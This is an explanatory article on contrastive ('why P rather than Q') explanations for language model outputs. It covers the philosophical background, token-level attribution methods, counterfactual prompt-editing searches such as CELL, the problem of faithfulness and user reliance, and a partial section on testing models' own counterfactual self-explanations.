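# Contrastive explanations for language model outputs and their effect on user trust

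## What does it mean to ask a chatbot "why this and not that"?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?". It gives the differences that favoured P over Q and leaves out what the two have in common. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, and psychologists adopted it to describe how people explain things in everyday conversation. It has since been taken up in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, P is the text the model generated and Q is some other text it could have generated. Designers hope that such an explanation will help users judge the answer, but it may only make the answer more persuasive.

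In an invented exchange, a user tells an assistant that she cycles four kilometres to a station and then catches a train at peak hour, when it carries only folding bikes. She adds that she lives on the third floor of a building without a lift and can spend £900. The assistant recommends a folding bike without a motor. She asks, "Why the folding bike?"

The useful answer depends on which alternative she had in mind, though the wording of her question is the same in each case. If she meant a full-size hybrid, the assistant should give the train's rule. If she meant an electric folding bike, the rule doesn't help, because that folds too, and the assistant should tell her that the electric models on sale cost more than £900 and are heavy to carry up the stairs. If she meant "rather than taking the bus to the station", neither answer helps, and the assistant has to tell her something about the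 bus.

### Fact and foil

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton started from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and most are useless as explanations. His later paper *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, which a farmer there blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to store enough food. They can both be right because they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton called the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, and AI researchers now use the same terms.

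Lipton rejects two accounts of how a cause explains a fact P rather than a foil Q. In one, we explain P by itself and then point out that P ruled out Q. If this were right, whatever explains P would explain it against every rival, but in the bike example the train's rule explains P against the hybrid and not against the electric model. The account also fails when the fact and foil could both have happened. Smith contracted paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from contracting it too.

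David Lewis's answer also fails. He holds that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton replies by supposing that Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

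In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things, Miller (2017) quotes Lipton's Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite something that caused P and had no counterpart in the events that led up to Q not happening. An invitation from Monash therefore explains why someone chose Monash over Oxford only if Oxford did not invite them too. Lipton modelled the rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except one.

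Hesslow had a similar idea in 1988, though Lipton apparently did not know of it. Miller credits Hesslow with the first clear definition, which has three parts: an object *a*, a reference class *R* of objects to compare with it, and a property *E* that *a* has and the members of *R* lack. If *a* is the folding bike and *R* contains only the hybrid, *E* can be "goes on the peak train". If *R* also includes the electric folding bike, that property no longer qualifies, because the electric folding bike has it too. The more foils a user has in mind, the fewer properties distinguish the chosen option from all of them.

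Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, built on Hesslow's account and described how people treat the causes that fact and foil share as background. For example, the war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for the atomic bombing of 1945, but it doesn't explain why the Americans used atomic rather than conventional weapons, because the two countries would have been at war in either case.

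Lipton left several questions open. One that matters a good deal for chatbots is how many differences an explanation should cite, since fact and foil seldom differ in only one way. Price and weight both count against the electric bike, for example, but its speed uphill counts in its favour. The Difference Condition also doesn't specify how an explanation should treat differences that favour the other option.

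### Why a short answer can be enough

Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and thought most people working in AI did not know two of the main findings. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear one or two causes, rarely the complete history. Both findings arise because people mostly ask "why" when something surprises them, meaning they expected one event (the foil) and saw another.

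The complete history is also too long to be useful. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car crash, only a few paragraphs long, that found a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. A foil shortens the explanation. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs; without a foil, one would also have to cover the wings, the eyes and the other features. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not shorten it, because, as Lipton showed, answering that amounts to listing every cause of P. A real foil is narrower than "not-P". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing, but a poor one if the alternative was tea.

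Two of Miller's remarks bear directly on design. First, giving one complete explanation for the folding bike and another for the electric one would leave the user to find the difference herself. Second, people find statistical statements unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so an assistant could truthfully reply that "folding" had scored higher than "electric", but Miller's evidence suggests that this would satisfy very few users.

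Philosophers disagree about whether all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts it is, and that he thinks traditional theories could cope even if it were. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions come from curiosity and have no implied foil. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a compatibilist position on which the whole dispute is about language. For chatbots, it matters little whether all explanation is contrastive, because users often have an alternative in mind.

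There is some evidence that people explain their choices by contrasting them with alternatives. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their reasoning, with no instructions about the form. The explanations explicitly contrasted the two candidate answers 76% of the time on one set of questions and 64% on the other. But every question offered exactly two answers, which tends to encourage comparison, so the rate in open conversation could be much lower.

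### Three uses of one word

AI papers use the word "contrastive" for at least three kinds of text, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A comparison of two outputs is closest to Lipton's account. In the bike exchange, the assistant would say it recommended the folding bike over the hybrid because the peak train takes only bikes that fold. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, uses "contrastive" only for answers to "Why x and not y?" and classifies "What if?" questions separately, as counterfactual explanation.

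*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) defines contrastive explanations differently, as those in which we modify the input and observe the effect on the model's prediction. Under this definition, the assistant would reply with a *counterfactual explanation*: "If the train took full-size bikes, I would have recommended the hybrid." This explanation is *valid* if the altered message does lead the assistant to recommend the hybrid, and *minimal* if no smaller change would. The survey also counts "even if" statements, which describe a change that leaves the output the same, such as "Even if you had £1,500 to spend, I would still have recommended the folding bike."

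*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that writers often conflate the comparison with the counterfactual, which is understandable because the train's rule appears in both. The distinction is clearer when the options differ in several ways. A comparison with the electric bike can cite its price and weight, but a counterfactual has to identify a change that would alter the recommendation. A bigger budget might be enough on its own, or the stairs might still rule the electric bike out. The change may also lead to an option nobody asked about: if the user had another £100, the assistant might recommend the bus. Miller also warns that some authors call the foil itself "the counterfactual". The foil is an outcome that did not occur, whereas the counterfactual in a causal claim is a situation in which some cause was missing.

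The last use of "contrastive" comes from experiments on whether readers catch a model's mistakes. There it describes a text that argues both that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. Some papers call this "dual", but *for-and-against explanation* is a clearer name. A text that only supports the answer is a *one-sided explanation*. For the folding bike, the case in favour is that it goes on the train, fits the budget and is light enough for the stairs. The case against might be that small wheels make four kilometres a chore, and that a cheap second-hand hybrid could be locked up at the station every morning instead of taken on the train.

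A for-and-against explanation needs no foil, and it may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Miller separates explanation from *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is good without trying to describe how the system made it. A for-and-against explanation consists of one justification and one attack, and readers should judge it by whether the arguments are sound. A comparison or a counterfactual, however, makes a claim about the model, and it can be false even when every reason it gives is good.

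### Why free text is harder to explain than a label

Much of this research developed around classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. *Alterfactual Explanations* notes that counterfactual explanations are still usually used for classification tasks. When a classifier sorts a loan application into "refuse", the only foil is "approve". Paranjape and colleagues worked with language models, but they too used only questions with two marked answers, so the fact and the foil were both given in advance.

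A chatbot's reply doesn't come with a list of alternatives. The user may be comparing the folding bike with another bike, with the bus, with a reply that began with a question, or with the same advice in a less confident tone. The fact to be explained is also unclear. A two-hundred-word reply contains a recommendation, a price, perhaps a warning, and a certain order of points, and "why did you say that?" could refer to any of them.

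Users also usually leave the foil unspoken. When someone asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) open *Why Someone Asked "Why"* with this story, then test how people work out which foil a questioner means. They wrote 15 vignettes. In one, Sally opens a window, somebody asks why, and participants choose among three readings of the question. Other groups read the same vignettes and chose either what they thought could happen next, what was closest to what did happen, or what could have happened instead. The last group's choices correlated best with the foils participants chose, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations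 about what could happen next. People seem to work out the foil by asking what would look surprising once the outcome is known.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the task to four language models. With three readings to choose from, blind guessing would match the most common human choice in about 5 of the 15 vignettes. Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Cross-entropy, a stricter measure, compares the whole spread of answers, with lower values meaning a closer fit. Two halves of the human sample scored 0.86 against each other, and spreading guesses evenly over the three readings would have scored about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). The best model did worse than both, at 1.65, probably because it kept returning one reading where people were divided.

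These figures call for some caution. The human majority was itself guessing what a fictional questioner meant, and ready-made options make the task easier than it is in a real chat. The newest of the four models dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. Regardless, Besch and Gerstenberg's practical advice to state the foil is easy to follow.

Sampling is a further difficulty. Chatbots commonly choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same message can produce a suggestion of a folding bike on Monday and a hybrid on Tuesday. For this or a similar reason, Besch and Gerstenberg put every question to every model 50 times and worked with percentages. If the user asks why the assistant changed its mind, Van Bouwel and Weber would class this as a contrast between two times, and under Lipton's rule, we would look for a cause that was present on Monday and absent on Tuesday. There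 may be none apart from chance. We can still explain which parts of her message made the folding bike a likelier reply than the hybrid.

### Faithfulness, reliance and agency

Suppose the assistant replies that the train's rule decided the matter. The user will probably find this convincing, because the rule is a good reason to buy a folding bike. But the rule may not have influenced the output, since the model might recommend folding bikes to anyone who mentions a station. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what determined the output. The assistant's reply is a *self-explanation*, an account of an output by the model that produced it, and it can be fluent and sensible but still unfaithful.

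The same goes for a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that some models generate before their answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted such traces among the features of real chatbot conversations and cautioned that the exported text does not reveal the model's internal computation. A user who doubts the explanation could delete the train's rule from her message and ask again, though she would have to ask more than once if the model samples its answers randomly.

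Designers don't always put faithfulness first. Miller concedes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, a convincing account might sometimes matter more than the true cause. The explainer and the user then have different goals, because the user is trying to understand the decision.

*Trust* is an attitude towards a system under uncertainty, whereas *reliance* is the act of following its output. Biswas and Lin take this distinction from research on human factors. The user may have little faith in the assistant but buy the bike anyway because she is in a hurry, or she may trust it and still ring the train company. *Overreliance* is following an output that is wrong. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the system's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and an explanation that makes people slightly more willing to accept every answer does not improve it.

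Chat logs record what users do, so they are better evidence of reliance than of trust. Biswas and Lin looked at 368,644 exchanges in which a user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them and carried on in the rest. A language model assigned these labels, and one human coder reviewed a sample of its positive cases. The other 71.3% does not measure overreliance, because the study did not establish which answers were wrong, and users may have checked some of them outside the chat. They had little to check against inside it, since only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address, although 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority.

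*Agency* takes in more than either trust or reliance, and it has four parts that call for different measurements.

- Independent judgement is the user's ability to assess the recommendation for herself. Would she notice if the assistant had the train's rule wrong? Experimenters can test this by including wrong answers and counting how many people reject them.
- Power to change the outcome is whether she can correct an assumption, such as the budget, and get a recommendation that takes the correction into account. A *what-if control*, an interface element for changing an input and seeing the new output, is meant to provide it.
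- Skill is what she keeps when the assistant is gone. A test would have her choose a bike for her brother, with different stairs and a different train, and no help.
- Felt control is her own rating of how far she was in charge, normally from a questionnaire.

A budget slider that doesn't affect the recommendation might make her feel more in control while giving her no actual control. A for-and-against explanation might improve her judgement but leave her feeling less sure of herself. A study that measured only how much control participants felt they had provides evidence about the last item on the list, but not about the other three.

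## How can a contrast be computed from the model?

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a single token, the question "why P rather than Q?" can therefore be stated exactly as "which parts of the text so far raised P's score relative to Q's?" Whole replies are harder to compare this way because the same advice can be worded in thousands of ways, so researchers have mostly looked for a small change to the prompt that produces a different answer.

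### One word against another

GPT-2, a 2019 model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution method, which scores each word of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output, tends to pick out "from". This is correct but not very helpful, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", and "crying" and "walking" would also fit. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) therefore scores each word by its effect on the gap between the fact, "barking", and a foil. The word that stands out is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

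Erasure is the easiest of their methods to follow. We remove one word from the prompt, run the model again and note how far the fact's score falls. The contrastive version does the same for the foil and subtracts:

contrastive score of a word = (fall in the fact's score without it) − (fall in the foil's score without it)

A word's score is positive if it helps the fact more than the foil, negative if it helps the foil more, and zero if it helps both equally.

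Suppose the model completes the prompt "Amanda was respected by some ___" with "waitresses", and we want to know why it did not write "waitress". The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | "waitresses" | "waitress" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Without "some" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Without "respected" | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary erasure uses only the column for "waitresses". Removing "respected" lowers the score by 2 points and removing "some" lowers it by 1, so "respected" ranks first. Contrastive erasure reverses the order, giving "some" a score of (5 − 4) − (3 − 4) = 2 and "respected" a score of (5 − 3) − (3 − 1) = 0. "Respected" makes a word for a person more likely to come next, but it raises the scores of "waitress" and "waitresses" equally, so it belongs to what Hilton called the background that fact and foil share.

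A gap of 2 between two logits means the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the first word as the second, and a gap of 0 means the two are equally likely. In this example, the word "some" accounts for all of the model's leaning towards the plural.

Changing the foil to "pictures" changes the explanation. Suppose "pictures" scores 1 with the complete prompt, 0 without "some" and 2 without "respected". Then "some" gets (5 − 4) − (1 − 0) = 0, because the target and the foil are both plural, and "respected" gets (5 − 3) − (1 − 2) = 3, because pictures can't respect anyone. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the same sentence to make this point in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*.

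Erasure runs the model once for every word it removes, so it is slow on long prompts. Yin and Neubig's other two methods use gradients instead. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly the gap between fact and foil changes as each number changes. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for every token in the prompt. The *contrastive gradient norm* adds up the sizes of a token's gradients and ignores their signs, so it shows how much a word matters but not which of the two outputs it makes more likely. *Contrastive gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to and adds up the products. The sign of the total indicates which output the word makes more likely. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

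Methods also differ in how they remove a word. Yin and Neubig set the numbers that represent it to zero, which gives the model a kind of input that ordinary text rarely produces. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping the position and letting any token in the vocabulary fill it, so that the comparison is with an unknown word instead of a missing one. Its scores have no foil, though there is no obvious obstacle to adding one.

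### Does the contrast pick out the right words?

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For 12 types of pair, they wrote a rule that identifies the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They then checked how high each method ranked that word. Their main measure, the mean reciprocal rank, equals 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

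Contrastive scores did better overall on both GPT-2 and the slightly larger GPT-Neo. They helped most when the deciding word was farther back in the sentence. On pronoun gender, as in "Katherine can't help herself", contrastive erasure raised GPT-2's figure from 0.76 to 0.96.

But the contrast made results worse on one type of sentence, in which the deciding word comes directly before the noun, as "this" does in "Phillip was lifting this mouse". The waitress example is of this type. On these sentences, contrastive erasure lowered the figure for GPT-2 from 0.63 to 0.35, and contrastive gradient × input lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary gradient method probably did so well because it tends to choose the last word of the prompt, which happens to be correct here. But that can't be the full explanation, because on GPT-Neo contrastive erasure raised the figure for the same sentences from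 0.55 to 0.76. The scores above were invented to show how the arithmetic works, so they aren't evidence that GPT-2 behaves so neatly.

More fundamentally, a method scores well on the test by picking the word a grammarian would pick, but the model may get the grammar right for some other reason. If GPT-2 wrote "herself" because of a statistical quirk elsewhere in the sentence, a faithful explanation would point to that quirk and score lower.

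### Can people use it to predict the model?

Yin and Neubig also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had scored higher. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers in all. Depending on the pair, the student saw no explanation, an ordinary one or a contrastive one. In half of the sentences, GPT-2 had given the higher score to the word that wasn't in the original text, so students couldn't do well simply by choosing the better English.

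| What the student saw | Correct predictions | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. Adding the foil improved the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the conventional limit for significance. It improved their opinion of the explanations much more, at least for erasure, where the share they called useful rose by 18 points. With contrastive erasure, students also predicted better when they had called the explanation useful (71% correct) than when they had not (54%).

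Students found it harder to predict GPT-2's choice in sentences where it differed from the original text. They were right 48% of the time without help and 52% with either contrastive method, which is still close to chance.

The students also saw the explanation for the same sentence they were judging. Simulatability might be lower in the stricter sense, where people read an explanation of one output and then predict the model's output on new inputs. An explanation computed from the answer can also reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig thought this a minor risk for highlighted words, but in a contrastive display the highlighting depends on which of the two words the model chose.

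### The trouble with gradients

Feng and colleagues object to gradient methods because a gradient describes only what happens when an input changes by a tiny amount. Using it to estimate the effect of a whole word means assuming that the gap between fact and foil keeps changing at the same rate, as if the model were linear. Language models are far from linear, and they argue that the resulting errors can grow as models gain layers.

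Their own method applies the model's final scoring step after every word of the prompt, rather than only after the last, as is usual. In the Amanda sentence, we would record the gap between the scores of "waitresses" and "waitress" after "by" and again after "some", and credit "some" with the difference. This takes a single run of the model. Another version starts with the last word, adds the earlier words one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes to that gap. In both versions the credit is approximate because it depends on the order in which the words are added.

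To compare the methods, they blanked out the whole prompt, restored the words in each method's order of importance, starting with the most important, and measured how far the fact's probability recovered relative to the foil's. A better explanation produces a higher average. On GPT-2, contrastive gradient × input scored 64.7 and the best version of the new method scored 70.5. On Llama 2, a larger model, the scores were 59.7 and 65.5.

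The same comparison should also worry anyone who uses contrastive gradients, because integrated gradients, an older method with no foil, scored 63.7 on GPT-2 and 60.0 on Llama 2. By this measure, the foil added about a point on the first model and nothing on the second. The criticism doesn't apply to contrastive erasure, which removes the word and runs the model again without any linear assumption. But Feng and colleagues left contrastive erasure out of their comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether the new method improves on it.

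### Longer prompts and real mistakes

All of this evidence comes from short sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried word-level contrasts on mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks, with prompts of up to about 12,000 tokens. They took a wrong token as the fact and a correct one as the foil, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the gap between the two tokens' logits among the parts of the layer below, and repeats the process layer by layer down to the words of the prompt.

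In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The scores showed that the word "commas" in the user's message did not count against the comma as it should have, though it did in a larger model of the same family. Failing to give weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Masking about two of the highest-scoring words was enough, on average, to move the model away from its error.

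The difficulty was finding a fact and a foil. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which the model left a correct path. They required that replacing it with the foil return the model to a correct path, and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. Suitable pairs existed for only 17% of the failures on tasks for AI agents, 20% in coding, 21% in following instructions and 41% in mathematics. Looser criteria would admit more cases, but most of these failures do not seem to result from one clearly wrong word. Even when a pair was found, many of the errors in mathematics stayed unexplained. In one, the model had correctly worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then got the next digit wrong. The models were small, with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and people sorted the cases by hand, so the proportions may differ for current chatbots.

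Foils are also harder to place in a conversation than in a test sentence. The assistant that recommends a folding bike may first write two sentences about the peak train. Those sentences are then part of its input when it generates the word "folding", so a contrast between "folding" and "hybrid" may attribute the choice to them instead of to anything the user wrote.

### From a word to a whole reply

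The other approach is to edit the prompt rather than the output. Two precursors, MiCE and Polyjuice, date from 2021. MiCE ("minimal contrastive editing") uses a model specially trained to fill in gaps, and alters a text until a classifier gives it a different label. Polyjuice generates alternative versions of a text, but a person has to specify the type of edit, such as negating a statement or replacing a word. MiCE can stop when the label changes, but this rule doesn't work for a chatbot, whose replies have no labels and differ at least slightly after almost any edit to the prompt.

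Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replaced the label with a score. The score takes the original prompt, the original reply and the new reply, and returns a number for how different the two replies are in some respect that the user cares about. The problem then becomes:

minimise *f*(original prompt, new prompt), subject to *g*(original prompt, original reply, new reply) ≥ δ

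Here *f* is the size of the edit, *g* is the score, and δ is the threshold above which two replies count as different. CELL measures the size of an edit by counting how many times it has masked and refilled part of the prompt. The search uses only the model's text output, so it also works on systems whose owners keep the probabilities and internals private.

In the bike exchange from the previous section, one round of the search would go like this:

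1. Mask a part of the user's message, so that "a train at peak hour" becomes "a train at ___ hour".
2. Have a second, smaller language model fill the gap, perhaps with "lunch".
3. Send the altered message to the assistant and collect its reply.
4. Score the new reply against the original. If the assistant now recommends the hybrid and the score passes the threshold, stop. Otherwise, try another part of the message or build on the most promising change so far.

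The output is the altered prompt and the reply it produced. In one published example, the prompt concerned right-wing conservatism, and Llama-3.1-8B answered that political trends are complex. When "right-wing" was removed, the model gave the opposite answer.

In the terms used so far, this is a counterfactual explanation. Yin and Neubig start with a fact and a particular foil and look for the words that separate them, whereas CELL starts with the fact alone and accepts any reply that differs enough. To ask "why not the hybrid?", a user would need a score for whether a reply recommends the hybrid. CELL lets users supply such a score, but Luss and colleagues did not test one of this kind.

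The search can test only the replacements that the gap-filling model produces. If that model replaces "£900" with "£500" and "£50" but never with a larger sum, the explanation will not show that a bigger budget would have led to the electric bike.

### Keeping the number of runs down

Luss and colleagues describe two ways to search. The simpler one, m-CELL, masks and refills each part of the prompt in turn. If no change passes the threshold, it keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats the process on the remaining parts. For a prompt of *n* words, the first round takes *n* altered prompts, the second *n* − 1, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 if the search runs to the end. The total is 78 for a 12-word question and 20,100 for a 200-word message.

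Trying every combination of 12 words would take 4,095 altered prompts, even with only one refill for each. The m-CELL search avoids most of these combinations by keeping the best change from each round, so it can miss a pair of changes that work only together. It may also end with a larger edit than necessary, because it never checks whether an early change is still needed once a later one has succeeded. In the previous section's terms, the search checks validity directly but only approximates minimality.

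The other version, CELL, starts with a budget for the number of times it may run the model. It generates a batch of altered prompts, some from the original and some from alterations it has already tried. It makes a few further changes to each and scores the results, then keeps the better half and spends more runs on each one that remains. If this fails, it begins again with a new batch. It stops when a reply passes the threshold. If the budget runs out first, it returns its best attempt, which may not be a valid counterfactual.

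A user can also mask several words at a time. Treating a 200-word message as 100 pairs of words reduces m-CELL's maximum from 20,100 altered prompts to 5,050, but makes the explanation coarser. When Luss and colleagues applied both versions to summarising news articles, the number of runs CELL needed levelled off as the articles grew longer, but they had to impose a two-minute limit on m-CELL.

### How well does CELL work?

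The main comparison used 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions that invite moral judgements. Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to write the edit directly, changing the prompt as little as possible so that the new answer would contradict the original. CELL's prompts led to a contradictory reply in 75 to 85% of cases, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed, compared with 12 to 15% for the directly written edits.

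The comparison behind these numbers favored CELL. CELL tries many edits and gets a score after each, while the rival method had one attempt and no feedback. CELL also searched for replies that a contradiction classifier would flag, and a classifier of the same kind decided which replies counted. The comparison does show that searching works better than a single guess, at least with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote the edits. On simple prediction tasks, models are better at proposing a change that works, though *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that their changes are far from minimal.

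Luss and colleagues also reported a *flip rate*, the share of prompts for which the search reached its threshold, and an *edit distance*, the number of word changes divided by the length of the original prompt. The ranges below cover two Llama models and masks of one to three words.

| Score and method | Flip rate | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, m-CELL | 54–66% | 0.16–0.34 |
| Contradiction, CELL | 58–79% | 0.19–0.32 |
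| Preference, m-CELL | 85–90% | 0.12–0.25 |
| Preference, CELL | 88–95% | 0.16–0.29 |

For a 12-word question, an edit distance of 0.19 to 0.32 means changing roughly two to four words. That would be a small edit to a paragraph, but it can change what a question this short is about.

The gap between the two halves of the table comes from the choice of score. The *contradiction* score measures how likely it is that the new reply contradicts the old one. The *preference* score comes from a model trained to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful, and it counts the new reply as different when it is sufficiently less helpful. With the same prompts and models, CELL could almost always make the reply worse but often couldn't make it contradict the old one. A third score, which Luss and colleagues used for summaries, is higher when the new reply shares fewer words with the original.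 It would count the same bike recommendation in different words as a flip, so a high flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

No users took part in these evaluations. Luss and colleagues used another language model, Prometheus 2, to judge whether CELL's edited prompts or directly written ones stayed closer to the originals. It chose CELL's prompts in 51 to 61% of cases and the directly written ones in 36 to 48%. They considered asking people to predict the model's output, as researchers had done for classifiers, but decided against it because people cannot predict a whole reply. Yin and Neubig had already avoided this problem by giving people two options to choose from. A study of CELL could show people an altered prompt and its reply, give them a new prompt, and ask which of two replies the model had produced. Until someone does this, we don't know whether CELL's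 explanations help readers predict how the model will respond to new prompts.

Luss and colleagues also do not appear to have rerun the unchanged prompt as a control. Their contradiction score includes a reference value, but it compares the original reply with itself, not with a second reply to the same prompt. This matters because a model that samples its words can contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same. If two replies to the same prompt contradict each other 5% of the time, a search that tries 20 ineffective edits would still find a contradiction with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and would present the last edit as the reason.

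Chance probably does not explain most of CELL's success. Its success rate was 75% even at the least random setting, where repeated replies should vary little. The rate rose to 84–85% at the more random settings, so some of the extra contradictions may have been accidents, but it is impossible to tell how many without the control.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit that includes both versions of the CELL search and lets the user choose among four scores. But the search can still end on an edit that changes the subject. If it turned "Which bike should I buy?" into "Which lock should I buy?", the assistant would recommend a lock, and the result would be a valid counterfactual. The change in the answer would be hardly informative, though, because the edited prompt asks a different question. A search that counts edited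 words cannot distinguish a change in the user's circumstances from a change of subject.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, present a method for explaining why a model's replies tend to have some property, such as a toxic tone or a political slant. They believe they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs, although CELL came earlier. To account for randomness in the replies, the method runs the original prompt 10 or 100 times, has a classifier label every reply, and combines the labels into one score. It then masks part of the prompt with underscores and repeats the procedure. An explanation is a set of words or sentences that, when masked, brings the score below a chosen threshold, provided that no smaller set within it does the same.

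The introductory example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". GPT-2 usually responded with a bleak story, but some of its 100 stories were cheerful, so a single run without "horrible" could not have shown the word's effect. Over 100 runs without the word, the average sentiment rose from negative to positive, which makes "horrible" the explanation. Many of those stories were still bleak, so if the method had required that bleak stories almost never occur, it would have returned a different explanation or none.

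In case studies of political leaning and toxicity with two small models, a single word was usually enough. In a third case study, on sentiment, Goethals and colleagues masked whole sentences, and explanations averaged about two sentences. The method tests each word or sentence alone, then tries combinations from smallest to largest, skipping any that contain an explanation it has already found. This comes closer to finding minimal explanations than CELL does, but each candidate needs at least ten runs, compared with one for CELL. Masking also gives less information than refilling, because it can show that the word "£900" mattered but not how much more money would have changed the advice.

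The classifier can bring back the foil that CELL leaves out. Goethals and colleagues used classifiers for political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, but their method would work just as well with one that recorded which bike each reply recommended. The user could then ask which parts of her message kept the assistant from recommending the hybrid in most of its replies.

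## Can a model correctly say what would have changed its answer?

Few users will search over altered prompts, as CELL does, to find out what would have changed a chatbot's answer. Most will just ask it something like "What would have made you recommend the hybrid?", and it will reply fluently without rerunning anything. The reply is a counterfactual self-explanation. Unlike a vaguer account, it makes a prediction that we can check by making the change it describes and rerunning the model.

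### Testing a stated change

To test this, an experimenter asks the model a question, asks what change to the input would have altered its answer, and then runs the model on the changed input. The last step needs a new conversation, because a model with its earlier reply still in context may just repeat that reply.

In a hypothetical case, a model reads a patient's record and classifies a systolic blood pressure of 150 as high risk. When asked what would have to be different, it replies that 110 would have been low risk. We run it on the same record with 110 and it answers "low risk", so the counterfactual is valid. But when we run it on every reading in between, it classifies 130 and above as high risk and anything lower as low risk, so a reading of 129 would have been enough.

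The model's statement is true but likely to mislead. People usually expect a counterfactual to describe the smallest change that matters, so a doctor who reads "110" may assume the model would still classify 120 as high risk. She would then be wrong about the model's answer for any similar patient with a reading between 111 and 129.

We can measure the error as a fraction of the range of possible readings. If the records allow readings from 90 to 190, the stated change of 40 points covers 0.40 of the range, and the smallest sufficient change covers 0.21. The difference, 0.19, is the *excess distance*. When the input has several features, we can average the fractions for each change over all of them. This average is called Gower's distance.

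Asking for the smallest change can produce the opposite error, an edit too small to change the classification. For example, the model might reply "140" but still classify 140 as high risk.

### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

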